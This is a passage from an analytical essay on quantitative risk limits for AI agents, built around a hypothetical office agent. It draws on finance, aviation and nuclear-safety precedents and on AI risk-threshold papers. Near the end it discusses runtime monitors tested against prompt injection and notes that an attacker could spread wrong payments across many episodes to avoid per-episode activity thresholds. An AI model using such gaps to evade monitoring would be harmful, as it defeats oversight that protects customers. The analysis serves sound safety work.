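The main technical objection to ES is that it is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which forecasters get the best average score by stating its true value. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a rule. VaR is also elicitable; for 99% VaR, the rule can give 99 penalty points for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 point for each dollar by which it falls below the forecast. Gneiting (2011) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no such rule exists for ES.

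For example, everyone in one group of customers might lose $200, while in another group of the same size, a quarter lose $400 and the rest lose nothing. The average loss in the worst half of each group is $200. A scoring rule that worked for this measure would give $200 the best average score in each group, and therefore in the two groups combined. But in the combined group, an eighth of customers lose $400 and half lose $200, so the average loss in the worst half is $250, and the rule would give the best score to the wrong answer.

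Acerbi and Szekely (2014) argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that ES can be backtested, which some critics had denied. They said that elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts, but not for testing whether one forecast is consistent with the results. One of their tests compares the total of all losses beyond the VaR with the total implied by the ES forecast. If a bank forecasts a 97.5% ES of $10 million on each of 250 days, it should expect about six losses beyond its VaR, totalling about $62.5 million. A total of $125 million would suggest that the forecast was too low, because losses beyond the VaR were either more frequent or larger than expected. To calculate how likely such a total is by chance, the bank needs to have stored its full forecast of the tail, which is more work than storing one VaR figure.

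Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, then showed that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. In the example, the two groups have the same ES but different VaRs at the 50% level ($200 and zero), so no single pair of numbers is right for both and the contradiction disappears. Rival ES forecasts can therefore be ranked as long as each comes with a VaR forecast. This largely answers the theoretical objection, but it doesn't supply any more data.

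The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* is a compromise that uses ES to determine capital but still requires backtests that count how often losses exceed a one-day VaR. These backtests use the 99% VaR for the whole bank, and both the 97.5% and 99% VaR for each trading desk. Using two levels gives some information about the shape of a desk's tail, but a loss of 10 times the VaR still counts as one exception, the same as a loss slightly above it. Banks may run other tests, but the required count can't show whether the ES is right.

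### Too few large losses

For an AI agent, the shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than elicitability. A bank that estimates 97.5% ES from 250 trading days has about six days in the tail. The office company has even less data on large errors, because version B makes only five $900,000 errors in 2 million episodes, or 1 in 400,000. A trial of 300,000 episodes has a 47% chance of containing none of them. Version B would then appear to make only $1,000 errors and could easily look safer than version A. At five large errors a year, the company would need 20 years to see the 100 or so that a reasonably precise estimate requires.

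VaR also requires data about rare cases. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a 99.9% level "meaningless" for anyone who isn't sure about the tails of the distribution, and the office agent's limit corresponds to 99.999%. But ES also depends on the size of the losses, so a single case can change it enormously. If one of version A's customers had lost $10 million instead of $10,000, the 99% ES would have risen from $5,500 to about $1 million, while the VaR would have stayed at $1,000. This robustness, as statisticians would call it, is convenient for a regulator who wants steady numbers, but VaR is robust because it ignores the size of the loss that matters most. Insurance supervisors disagree about which to use. Rau-Bredow notes that the Swiss solvency test uses ES, while the international association of insurance supervisors supports VaR on practical grounds,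 though it accepts that ES is better in theory.

The company could partly fill the gap with its ordinary payment records. It has seen few wrong payments, but it knows the size of every correct one. If errors are equally likely at any payment size and 1 payment in 1,000 exceeds $100,000, then about 1 wrong payment in 1,000 will too. This would give a usable estimate of severity from a small number of errors. The estimate would be unreliable if the agent made errors more often on large invoices than on small ones, or if a fraudster chose the amount.

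### Tiers, tail averages and caps

A company that wants its limits to reflect severity can set a separate limit for each level of harm, limit the average loss across the worst outcomes, or cap the damage that one episode can do.

Severity tiers extend the two limits that the office company already has. It could add a limit for losses above $10,000:

| Violations covered | Limit per episode | Average per year at the limit |
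|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Loss above $10,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 |
| Loss above $1 million | 5 in a billion | 0.01 |

Version A meets all three limits, while version B breaks the middle one with its five errors of $900,000. Tiers are the best choice when harms have no common price. Managers can decide that leaking a medical record belongs in a higher tier than sending a meeting invitation to the wrong person, without putting a dollar value on either. But severity still doesn't count within a tier, so a loss of $11,000 is treated like one of $999,000. The top tier is also nearly impossible to test, because at a test error of 5% the company would need about 600 million trial episodes without a severe error.

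A limit on the tail average has no such boundaries. Shabadi and Alur (2025) apply the idea to tasks that several AI agents carry out in sequence in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*. They assign a loss to each agent's run, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle or how much false information a language model produced. Their algorithm searches for the sequence of agents with the lowest VaR, and can estimate CVaR by averaging VaR over several levels. It worked well on navigation and resource-use tasks resembling video games, where a simulator can produce as many runs as necessary. They define a sequence's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it. That suits a drone, where the closest approach matters, but it undercounts losses that add up. If two agents each make a wrong payment of $50,000, the sequence's loss is recorded as $50,000 instead of $100,000.

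A tail average is most useful when losses are in money and errors are common enough to measure. For example, an agent that approves small refunds might make several mistakes a day, mostly between $5 and $500, so its owner would soon have hundreds of cases from which to estimate the tail. The office agent's payment errors are rare, so the estimate would depend mostly on whether a large one had happened yet.

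A hard cap avoids the estimation problem. If the payment system blocks the agent from spending more than $50,000 in an episode without a person's approval, the episode's payment loss can't exceed $50,000 as long as the block works and people don't approve wrong payments. ES is then at most $50,000 at every level, whatever the distribution. If the agent also meets its violation limit, its wrong payments will cost at most 20 × $50,000, or $1 million, in an average year. The cap has to apply to the episode's total, since an agent could otherwise exceed it by making several smaller payments. The cap also doesn't limit how many episodes might go wrong together.

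A cap is the best protection against catastrophic payments if few legitimate tasks need to exceed it. If customers often pay invoices of $200,000, staff will have to approve so many payments that they may stop checking them. Caps are less effective for email. The company can limit the number of outside recipients or block certain attachments, but one message to one person can reveal a trade secret. It would therefore still need severity tiers, with a strict limit on disclosing confidential documents and a looser one for other misdirected messages.

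## How should the number be chosen?

The office agent's limit of 1 in 100,000 has so far been an assumption. A company could choose such a limit by copying another industry, by working back from the harm it can tolerate, by weighing costs against benefits, or by comparing the agent with the people who used to do the work. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries chose their limits. Most seem to have copied them from another industry or country, and few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

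### Aviation's one in a billion

Regulators derived aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour from how safe flying already was, rather than from a judgement about how safe it ought to be. *AMJ25.1309*, European regulators' advice for aircraft designers, explains the reasoning. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Faults in the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of that risk. The regulators thought new designs should do no worse, so they allowed all system faults together to cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours.

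That total is of little use to an engineer who works only on the brakes. Regulators therefore divided it among "failure conditions", such as the loss of all braking. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the usual assumption is 100 failure conditions per large aircraft that could cause a fatal accident:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour.

The famous figure therefore applies to one failure condition, not to a whole aircraft. It also depends on how many failure conditions regulators assumed, and they used a round number rather than a count. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit would be ten times stricter for the same overall accident rate.

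In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the figure of about 1 in a billion per flight-hour, but only as the maximum probability of a condition that could kill many people. The limit is about 1 in 10 million if the condition could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 1 in 100,000 if it could cause distress and perhaps injuries.

The office company can't copy one of these numbers directly, because an episode is a different unit from a flight-hour and a misdirected email is less serious than a crash. A limit of 1 in a billion per episode would allow the agent one violation every 500 years. The company could still copy the method. If it listed 20 ways in which the agent might break the rule, such as choosing the wrong recipient or paying an invoice twice, it could allow each a probability of 1 in 2 million. The list would be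 the weak point, because the traditional methods assume that engineers can identify most failures in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that this is much harder for a system that works in open-ended surroundings.

Aviation's numbers also suit random part failures better than design flaws. An agent's mistakes are more like design flaws, because an agent that misreads a certain kind of invoice will probably misread the next one too. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA relies on disciplined checking of requirements and design, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. It considers mistakes by crews and maintenance workers infeasible to assign probabilities to. It also says that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic condition is sufficiently improbable, and it requires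 that no single failure can cause one.

That last rule applies to agents better than the number does. The office company could require that a wrong payment above $1 million take at least two independent failures, for example the agent making a mistake and the person who approves large payments failing to catch it.

### Britain's two nuclear limits

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses two limits. Under the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), any one person's yearly risk of death from accidents is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, inspectors seek no further improvement as long as the estimate is credible. Koessler and colleagues give both figures per plant-year, but the figures in the draft are for the risk to an individual. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, both limits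 are ten times stricter.

The numbers have no legal status. The law requires operators to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, and between the two limits inspectors press them to do so. According to Koessler and colleagues, operators have typically done enough when the cost of a further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

The office company could use the same structure. It could refuse to run an agent with a violation probability above 1 in 100,000, stop looking for improvements below 1 in 10 million, and make every reasonable improvement in between. This would help because a company that has a single limit and optimises for usefulness tends to end up exactly at that limit.

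Unlike a limit per episode, the nuclear limits also protect individuals. If the company has 1,000 customers, the average customer runs 2,000 episodes a year and has about a 2% chance of suffering a violation. A customer who runs 20,000 episodes has an 18% chance. To protect heavy users, the company would need a second limit, set per customer, or stricter checks for them.

ONR also warns operators not to justify a period of higher risk solely by averaging it over a longer time. By that standard, the office company couldn't defend a week with a faulty version by saying the year's average was still below 1 in 100,000.

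Precedents for acceptable risk vary so widely that a company has a good chance of finding one that supports a convenient number. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Many regulators do use the same figure for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year, but they may only have copied one another.

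### Working down from tolerable harm

A company can instead decide how much harm it would tolerate in a year and calculate the limit from that:

ε = tolerable annual harm ÷ (exposure × average harm per violation).

If the office company tolerates $200,000 of harm a year and expects a violation to cost $10,000 on average, then

ε = 200,000 ÷ (2,000,000 × 10,000) = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. The formula ties the limit to exposure, so if the business doubles, the company must either halve the limit or openly decide to tolerate more harm.

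The limit depends heavily on the average harm per violation. Version A of the agent, whose worst errors cost $10,000, averages $3,250 per violation, which gives a limit of about 1 in 32,500. Version B, which occasionally makes a $900,000 error, averages $225,750, which gives a limit of about 1 in 2.3 million. If version B's large errors did not appear in a trial, the company would estimate the average at $1,000 and set the limit at 1 in 10,000, which is more than 200 times too loose.

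Somebody also has to choose the $200,000, because the formula doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. But managers, customers and insurers will probably find it easier to argue about a yearly sum than about a tiny probability.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply similar reasoning to people who misuse AI models. They want AI companies to share minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For each kind of attack they calculate

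expected annual harm = N × P × h.

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. For each kind of attack, the calculation subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. It then adds up these differences and multiplies the total by a factor for how easily people can get the model. The factor is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access, and it can exceed 1 for models that anyone can download.

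For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. Their benchmark is $1 billion, a damage figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. To keep the added harm below that, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what it would be with public access.

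The 1.5% is much less certain than it looks. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves. Their $500 billion starting point has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and varying it across that range would by itself move the answer from about 7.4% to 0.7%. They also leave out AI defences, which they think are most mature against simple attacks such as phishing, and these attacks cause nearly three quarters of the added harm. The $1 billion in the California law is for a single incident, while their total consists mostly of many small ones.

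Even at the low end of the interval, public access would add more than $1 billion of harm. But the lowest proposed cyber threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and doesn't use the dollar figures.

Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible number for biological weapons. Crime reports and realistic tests can correct a bad estimate of cyber harm, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is practically zero, nobody has observed how often the whole process succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Most existing tests measure knowledge and provide little evidence about the practical stages. Experts could estimate all three quantities, but no record exists to check their estimates against. The paper therefore specifies what evidence a threshold would need but does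 not set one.

The office company will see enough ordinary violations to correct its estimates of how often they happen and what they usually cost. But it may never see a wrong payment above $1 million, so a calculated limit for such payments would rest mainly on assumptions, which is another reason to block them.

### Weighing costs against benefits

In a cost-benefit analysis, the company keeps lowering the limit on violation probability until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it avoids. That cost includes tasks the agent refuses and time people spend waiting or approving its actions. The figures in this table are hypothetical, including the costs of $10,000 per violation and $5 per interruption.

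| Limit | Violations a year | Harm | Interruptions a year | Cost of interruptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | $2,000,000 | 20,000 | $100,000 | $2,100,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 40 | $400,000 | 60,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | $200,000 | 80,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 10 | $100,000 | 120,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | $20,000 | 400,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,020,000 |

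Tightening the limit from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000 costs $100,000 and avoids $200,000 of harm. Tightening it further to 1 in 200,000 would cost another $200,000 but avoid only $100,000 of harm, so the company stops at 1 in 100,000.

Britain's test for nuclear safety would require a lower probability. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean a cost of more than three times the benefit, the company would have to go to 1 in 200,000, which costs twice what it saves. It wouldn't have to go to 1 in a million, because that would cost another $1.4 million and avoid only $80,000 of harm.

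The result depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. Interruptions annoy its customers and cost it business, but much of the harm from violations falls on other people. If the company counted only the $1,000 it might pay in compensation for each violation, even going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 would cost $200,000 and save only $160,000, so it would accept 200 violations a year instead of 20.

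Benefits can be just as hard to measure. Shipping regulators adopted aviation's acceptable ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because some harms have no price. Cost-benefit analysis works reasonably well for the office agent's payment errors but badly for leaked medical records.

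### Comparing the agent with people

The company could also ask how often people make the same mistakes. If its customers' employees used to commit one violation in 20,000 tasks, requiring the agent to be at least as safe would set the limit at 1 in 20,000. A similar principle in European transport regulation, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires that a new system bring no more risk than existing ones. The comparison keeps a company from rejecting an imperfect agent in favour of people who make more mistakes.

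Comparing an agent with employees per task can also hide an increase in total harm. Suppose employees handled 200,000 tasks a year and committed 10 violations. An agent with a violation probability of 1 in 100,000 is five times safer per task, but if it handles 2 million tasks a year, it will commit about 20 violations. The increase may be acceptable if the extra 1.8 million tasks are worth doing, but the per-task comparison doesn't establish that. The human rate is also hard to measure, since few offices record every misdirected email.

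AI developers often use a different comparison, "marginal risk", which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' baselines include human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a competitor's model. If the baseline is always the latest model, risk can increase unnoticed. Ten releases that each raised the violation probability by 10% would multiply it by 2.6. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that compares itself with competitors may behave recklessly because it expects them to do so. The office company can avoid both problems by measuring the human rate once and keeping it as the baseline.

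The methods work best together. The company could use the human rate of 1 in 20,000 as a ceiling, set a lower limit based on how much harm it can tolerate, and use cost-benefit analysis to decide how far below that limit to go.

### Limits on risk or on capability?

Koessler and colleagues wrote mainly about the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided, whereas a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release.

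They argue that risk thresholds address harm directly, allow different dangers to be held to the same standard, and commit a company to a limit before it sees its own results. Their main argument against relying on thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. A threshold also gives a company a reason to lower its estimate instead of its risk. They suggest that outside assessors could help, or that several assessors could each estimate a single step of an attack, so that no one person controls the result.

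This compromise makes sense for catastrophes that nobody has observed, but less so for the office agent's ordinary violations, which the company can count. A record of the agent's wrong payments would be a better guide to its risk than a test of how well it reads invoices.

Developers have since published many capability thresholds but hardly any probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. No framework paired the severity of a harm with the probability of it that the developer would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gives an acceptable probability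 for such harm, so they have in effect defined a violation without setting a violation limit.

Stelling and colleagues also found that no developer documents how it set its risk tolerance, and that almost none mentions seeking outside advice or public input on it. No framework sets a measurable target for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

The scores involve judgement. They cover what developers publish, not what they do, and the evaluators' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write one of the frameworks. But anyone can easily confirm that the probabilities are missing.

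Little had changed by 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds. In September, the workshop paper on risk modelling still described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and gave "meaningful uplift" as an example of a phrase too vague to enforce consistently.

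### False precision

Putting a number on a risk can make a guess look like a measurement. Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop that the evidence behind estimates of AI risk is often weak. Standard tests show that a model has an ability but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident reports are incomplete, and experts are prone to bias. Most risk models also rely on the assumption that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified.

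Others reply that thresholds stated in words have the same uncertainty but hide it. In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, with the uncertainty stated, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one, which they can't do with a threshold like "severe" risk.

Separating the limit from the estimate resolves much of this dispute. A limit is a decision, so it can be exact, just as a speed limit can be even though speedometers aren't. False precision is a fault of estimates, including the estimates of harm and cost used to choose a limit. The FAA makes some allowance for imprecise estimates by accepting a calculated probability of up to three times the one-in-a-billion figure. The office company could choose a round number, publish the assumptions behind it, and give its estimate of the agent's violation probability as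 a range. Arguing over 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 110,000 is pointless when the average harm is uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Who accepts the risk?

The office company's customers choose to use the agent and benefit from it, but the patient whose record it sends to the wrong address neither chose to use it nor benefits from it. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds tend to reflect a utilitarian view, in which total harms and benefits matter most, whereas other approaches start from rights, fairness or the consent of the people affected.

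Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since nobody asks permission from every person mentioned in an ordinary email. But the total benefit is a poor justification to offer someone who bears the risk without benefiting. Some regulators give extra protection to people who can't easily protect themselves. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The office company could do something similar by letting customers require more approvals for their own payments but not loosen the limit on disclosing other people's data.

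### Should a company set its own limit?

A company knows its agent better than any regulator does, and it accepts some risk with every release whether or not it writes down a number. Even ONR expects nuclear operators to have their own risk criteria, which can differ from ONR's. But ONR's inspectors also judge the plant against their own levels and can intervene if the risk is too high.

Without such a check, a company that profits from a loose limit can also set and change that limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Anterola and colleagues describe how two companies' rules led to different treatment of similar models in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed its cyber capability as "High" and added safeguards. Mythos Preview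 completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy did not set one. California's law wouldn't have closed this gap, since it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks and not for missing a common minimum.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds now. Regulators are unlikely to choose a number for every office agent. It is more realistic for the company to publish its limit and the calculation behind it before testing begins, so that customers, insurers and regulators can challenge the figure before anyone knows whether the agent meets it.

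## How does risk per episode add up across many deployments?

The office agent runs 2 million times a year, so even a tiny violation probability per episode makes some violations almost certain. The average number per year is that probability multiplied by 2 million. Whether the violations are spread out or happen together depends on whether episodes go wrong independently.

### Independent episodes

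The formula behind the limit on catastrophic payments, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the probability of at least one violation in N independent episodes. Each episode avoids a violation with probability 1 − p, so all N avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−Np) when p is small. The simpler estimate Np is never too low, but it can be much too high. For an office agent exactly at its limit of 1 in 100,000, it works for a day but not for a month:

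| Period | Episodes | Np | Probability of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5,479 | 0.055 | 5.3% |
| Week | 38,462 | 0.38 | 32% |
| Month | 166,667 | 1.67 | 81% |
| Year | 2,000,000 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

The same formula applies to repeated attempts at a multi-stage task and to forecasts of the rarest failures.

Over a year, the company will care more about the number of violations than about whether there are any. For many independent episodes with a small p, the number follows a Poisson distribution:

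P(k violations) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ = Np.

With λ = 20, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, and the probability of 40 or more violations in a year is about 1 in 19,000. Episodes can have different violation probabilities, for example if payments are riskier than calendar entries. λ is then the sum of the individual probabilities, and the Poisson distribution is still a good approximation as long as each probability is small.

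### Steps inside an episode

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within an episode. For an episode with 8 independent steps to meet the limit of 1 in 100,000, each step can have a violation probability of at most about 1 in 800,000. With 25 steps, the maximum per step is about 1 in 2.5 million.

Steps are rarely independent, though, because what an agent has already done affects what can go wrong next. Sending an email is much riskier after the agent has read something confidential. The Markov model of Dhodapkar and Pishori allows for this by tracking the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels. From 285 recorded episodes, the researchers estimated how often an agent moves between levels in one step:

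| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Raising this matrix to the power h, with "violated" as a fifth state that an agent never leaves, gives the probability of a violation within h steps. An agent that starts out safe has about a 27% chance of a violation within 5 steps, 44% within 8, 85% within 25 and 99.9% within 100.

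For unlimited steps, the researchers calculated a probability of 1. They would have gotten the same result if every probability in the "violated" column were a thousand times smaller, so it can't be used to distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one. Agents can be compared by their probabilities over a finite number of steps, and Dhodapkar and Pishori recommend using the expected length of the task.

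The risk depends on the kind of task as well as the horizon. In research and communication tasks, an agent that had reached the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level. Combining all the tasks makes the mild level look riskier than the critical one (46% against 30% within five steps), because mild episodes come disproportionately from communication tasks. The office company would therefore need a separate matrix for each kind of task.

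The model also assumes that the next level depends only on the current one, but a statistical test rejected this assumption. Adding the two previous levels raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75% to 84%. A bigger problem for the office agent is that a few hundred episodes are too few to reveal transitions rare enough to matter for a limit of 1 in 100,000.

### Adding risks without assuming independence

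Boole's inequality gives an upper bound on the total risk, however the events are related:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

The sum of the episodes' probabilities can be too high, because it counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen together, but it can't be too low. The office company's limit on catastrophic payments therefore holds even if the episodes aren't independent, for example because they share a fault. If each of the year's 2 million episodes has a probability of at most 5 in a billion, the probability of at least one catastrophic payment that year is at most 1%.

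The inequality also implies that if individual limits add up to a joint limit, meeting each of them is enough to meet the joint limit. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to divide a risk budget. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces the method to Prékopa's 1999 work and compares it to dividing a scarce resource.

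Little of the risk budget is wasted if failures are rare and independent. If three parts each fail 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is then 2.97%, just under the bound of 3%. But if all three always fail together, that probability is only 1%, and the planner is three times stricter than necessary. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) criticises the method as conservative for this reason.

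### Equal shares and optimised shares

The simplest way to divide a risk budget is equally, as aviation regulators did with their 100 failure conditions. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) uses the example of a racing driver to explain why an equal split can be wasteful. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

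The office agent's yearly budget of 20 violations could similarly cover three parts of its work: payments, changes to shared records, and email. Suppose that limiting a part to v violations a year requires interrupting the agent K/v times so that a person can check an action. K is 16,000 for payments, which are easy to check against an invoice, 144,000 for shared records, and 576,000 for email. These figures are hypothetical.

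| Part | Violations, equal shares | Interruptions | Violations, optimised shares | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 6.67 | 2,400 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Shared records | 6.67 | 21,600 | 6 | 24,000 |
| Email | 6.67 | 86,400 | 12 | 48,000 |
| **Total** | **20** | **110,400** | **20** | **80,000** |

The optimised shares cause 28% fewer interruptions than equal shares at the same total risk. With equal shares, allowing slightly more risk saves interruptions at a rate of 360 per violation in payments and 12,960 in email, so moving some risk from payments to email reduces total interruptions. With the optimised shares, the rate is 4,000 in every part, so moving more risk would not reduce interruptions further.

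Real planning problems seldom have such a neat formula, so Ono and Williams find the shares iteratively. Their algorithm starts with equal shares and makes the best plan it can. It then takes some of the unused allowance from steps that have any, divides it among the steps where the limit constrains the plan, and plans again. Each round leaves the plan at least as good as before, though the algorithm may not find the best division.

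One test simulated an underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seafloor with at most a 5% chance of hitting it over 20 time steps. An older method produced a plan with an average height of 99 metres and a collision probability below 0.001%. A plan that optimised each time step's share of the 5% averaged 55 metres, with a collision probability of 3.7%. The unequal shares account for only part of the improvement, because the older method also used a looser bound than Boole's. Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation* reports 237 further problems, in which the optimised plans failed 3.8% of the time on average, again using most of the 5% allowance.

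Minimising interruptions treats all violations as equally bad. In the office example, it puts 12 of the 20 violations in email, where they may expose the data of people who never agreed to the risk. The company would have to weight violations by harm, or cap email's share, before running the optimisation.

### Risk budgets for AI agents

Shabadi and Alur use Boole's inequality to divide a risk budget among AI agents that work in sequence. In one navigation task, eight agents shared a 10% budget. The algorithm gave one agent 2.3% and another none, presumably because even the worst sampled run of that agent was good enough. The estimates stayed reasonable when the agents' losses were moderately correlated (up to 0.5), but became far too cautious when the losses were perfectly correlated.

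Their guarantee also includes an allowance for sampling error, which makes it hard to use for very small limits. Their formula requires more than a trillion runs to shrink this allowance to 1 in 100,000 for three agents, with 95% confidence and a budget divided into 100 units. The method is better suited to budgets of a few percent than to the office agent's smaller budget.

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) also divide a budget over time. Their proposed monitor estimates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and model, each of which has its own risk limit. If δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding any of these limits over the next T steps, the simplest division allows each component a probability of δ/(3T) of exceeding its limit at each step. Boole's inequality then guarantees that the total probability is at most δ.

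The guarantee requires that the monitor never underestimate a probability by more than a stated calibration error, and the company must subtract that error from each share. With δ at 1 in 100,000 and 20 steps, each share is 1 in 6 million. If the calibration error is larger than that, even an estimate of zero fails the condition. Banerjee and Raju say that users must establish calibration for each deployment, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so this precisely. Moreover, the theorem bounds the chance of exceeding a risk limit, which is different from the chance of a violation.

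*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) avoids tiny probabilities by keeping running totals of things that are easy to observe: an agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text it processes. Each total's threshold is the 95th percentile of normal episodes of the same kind. When a total crosses its threshold, the system holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. The system also blocks any action that breaks an explicit instruction, such as a spending limit.

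Du and colleagues tested the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On the hardest of four benchmarks, successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks. On the other three, successful attacks fell to 1.4% or less. Most of the protection came from the explicit rules and the limits on which tools the agent could use. On one benchmark where they tested each part separately, the running totals reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but also reduced completed tasks from 63.6% to 57.3%.

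These thresholds limit activity, which is only a rough guide to risk. By design, about 5% of normal episodes exceed each threshold. For the office agent, that would be 100,000 episodes a year per threshold, and by Boole's inequality at most 300,000 would exceed at least one of the three. This is tolerable because the agent rechecks these episodes itself, so no person has to. The totals also restart with every episode, which is a more serious limitation. An attacker who emails 10,000 customers could cause one wrong payment in each of 10,000 episodes without unusual activity in any of them.

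### When copies fail together

A common-cause failure is a set of failures produced together by one shared fault. Copies of an AI agent are especially prone to them because they run the same model, usually with the same instructions and tools. For example, consider two versions of the office agent. Agent A violates independently in 1 episode in 100,000. Agent B never commits a violation, except that in one year out of 1,000 a bad update raises its violation probability to 1% for the whole year. Agent B then commits

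2,000,000 × 1% = 20,000 violations.

Averaged over 1,000 years, that is also 20 a year, so both agents have an overall violation probability of 1 in 100,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations a year | 20 | 20 |
| Violations in a typical year | 12 to 29 | 0 |
| Probability of 40 or more in a year | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% value at risk, in violations | 31 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall, in violations | 33 | 2,000 |

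The per-episode limit doesn't distinguish between these agents. Boole's inequality doesn't either, since it bounds the probability of at least one violation, not how many occur together. Value at risk is misleading here because it makes B look safer. Even at the 99.9% level, B's value at risk is zero. Expected shortfall does show the problem, but only if the calculation includes the bad update. Ten years of records would probably not show it, since B has a 99% chance of going that long without a violation.

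Some customers might still prefer B. A small firm that could survive one misdirected email but not repeated ones might choose B for its 999 years without a violation. But 20,000 violations in one year could bankrupt the company, and could harm the public by overwhelming the people who have to correct the mistakes.

Running several different models would reduce the danger if they failed in different circumstances, but there is a little evidence that they may not. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with a second model from the same developer, and agents moved from mild risk to a violation at almost the same rate (11.6% of steps against 11.9%). They had only 19 episodes from the second model, but the result fits their suggestion that the task and the available tools matter more than the model.

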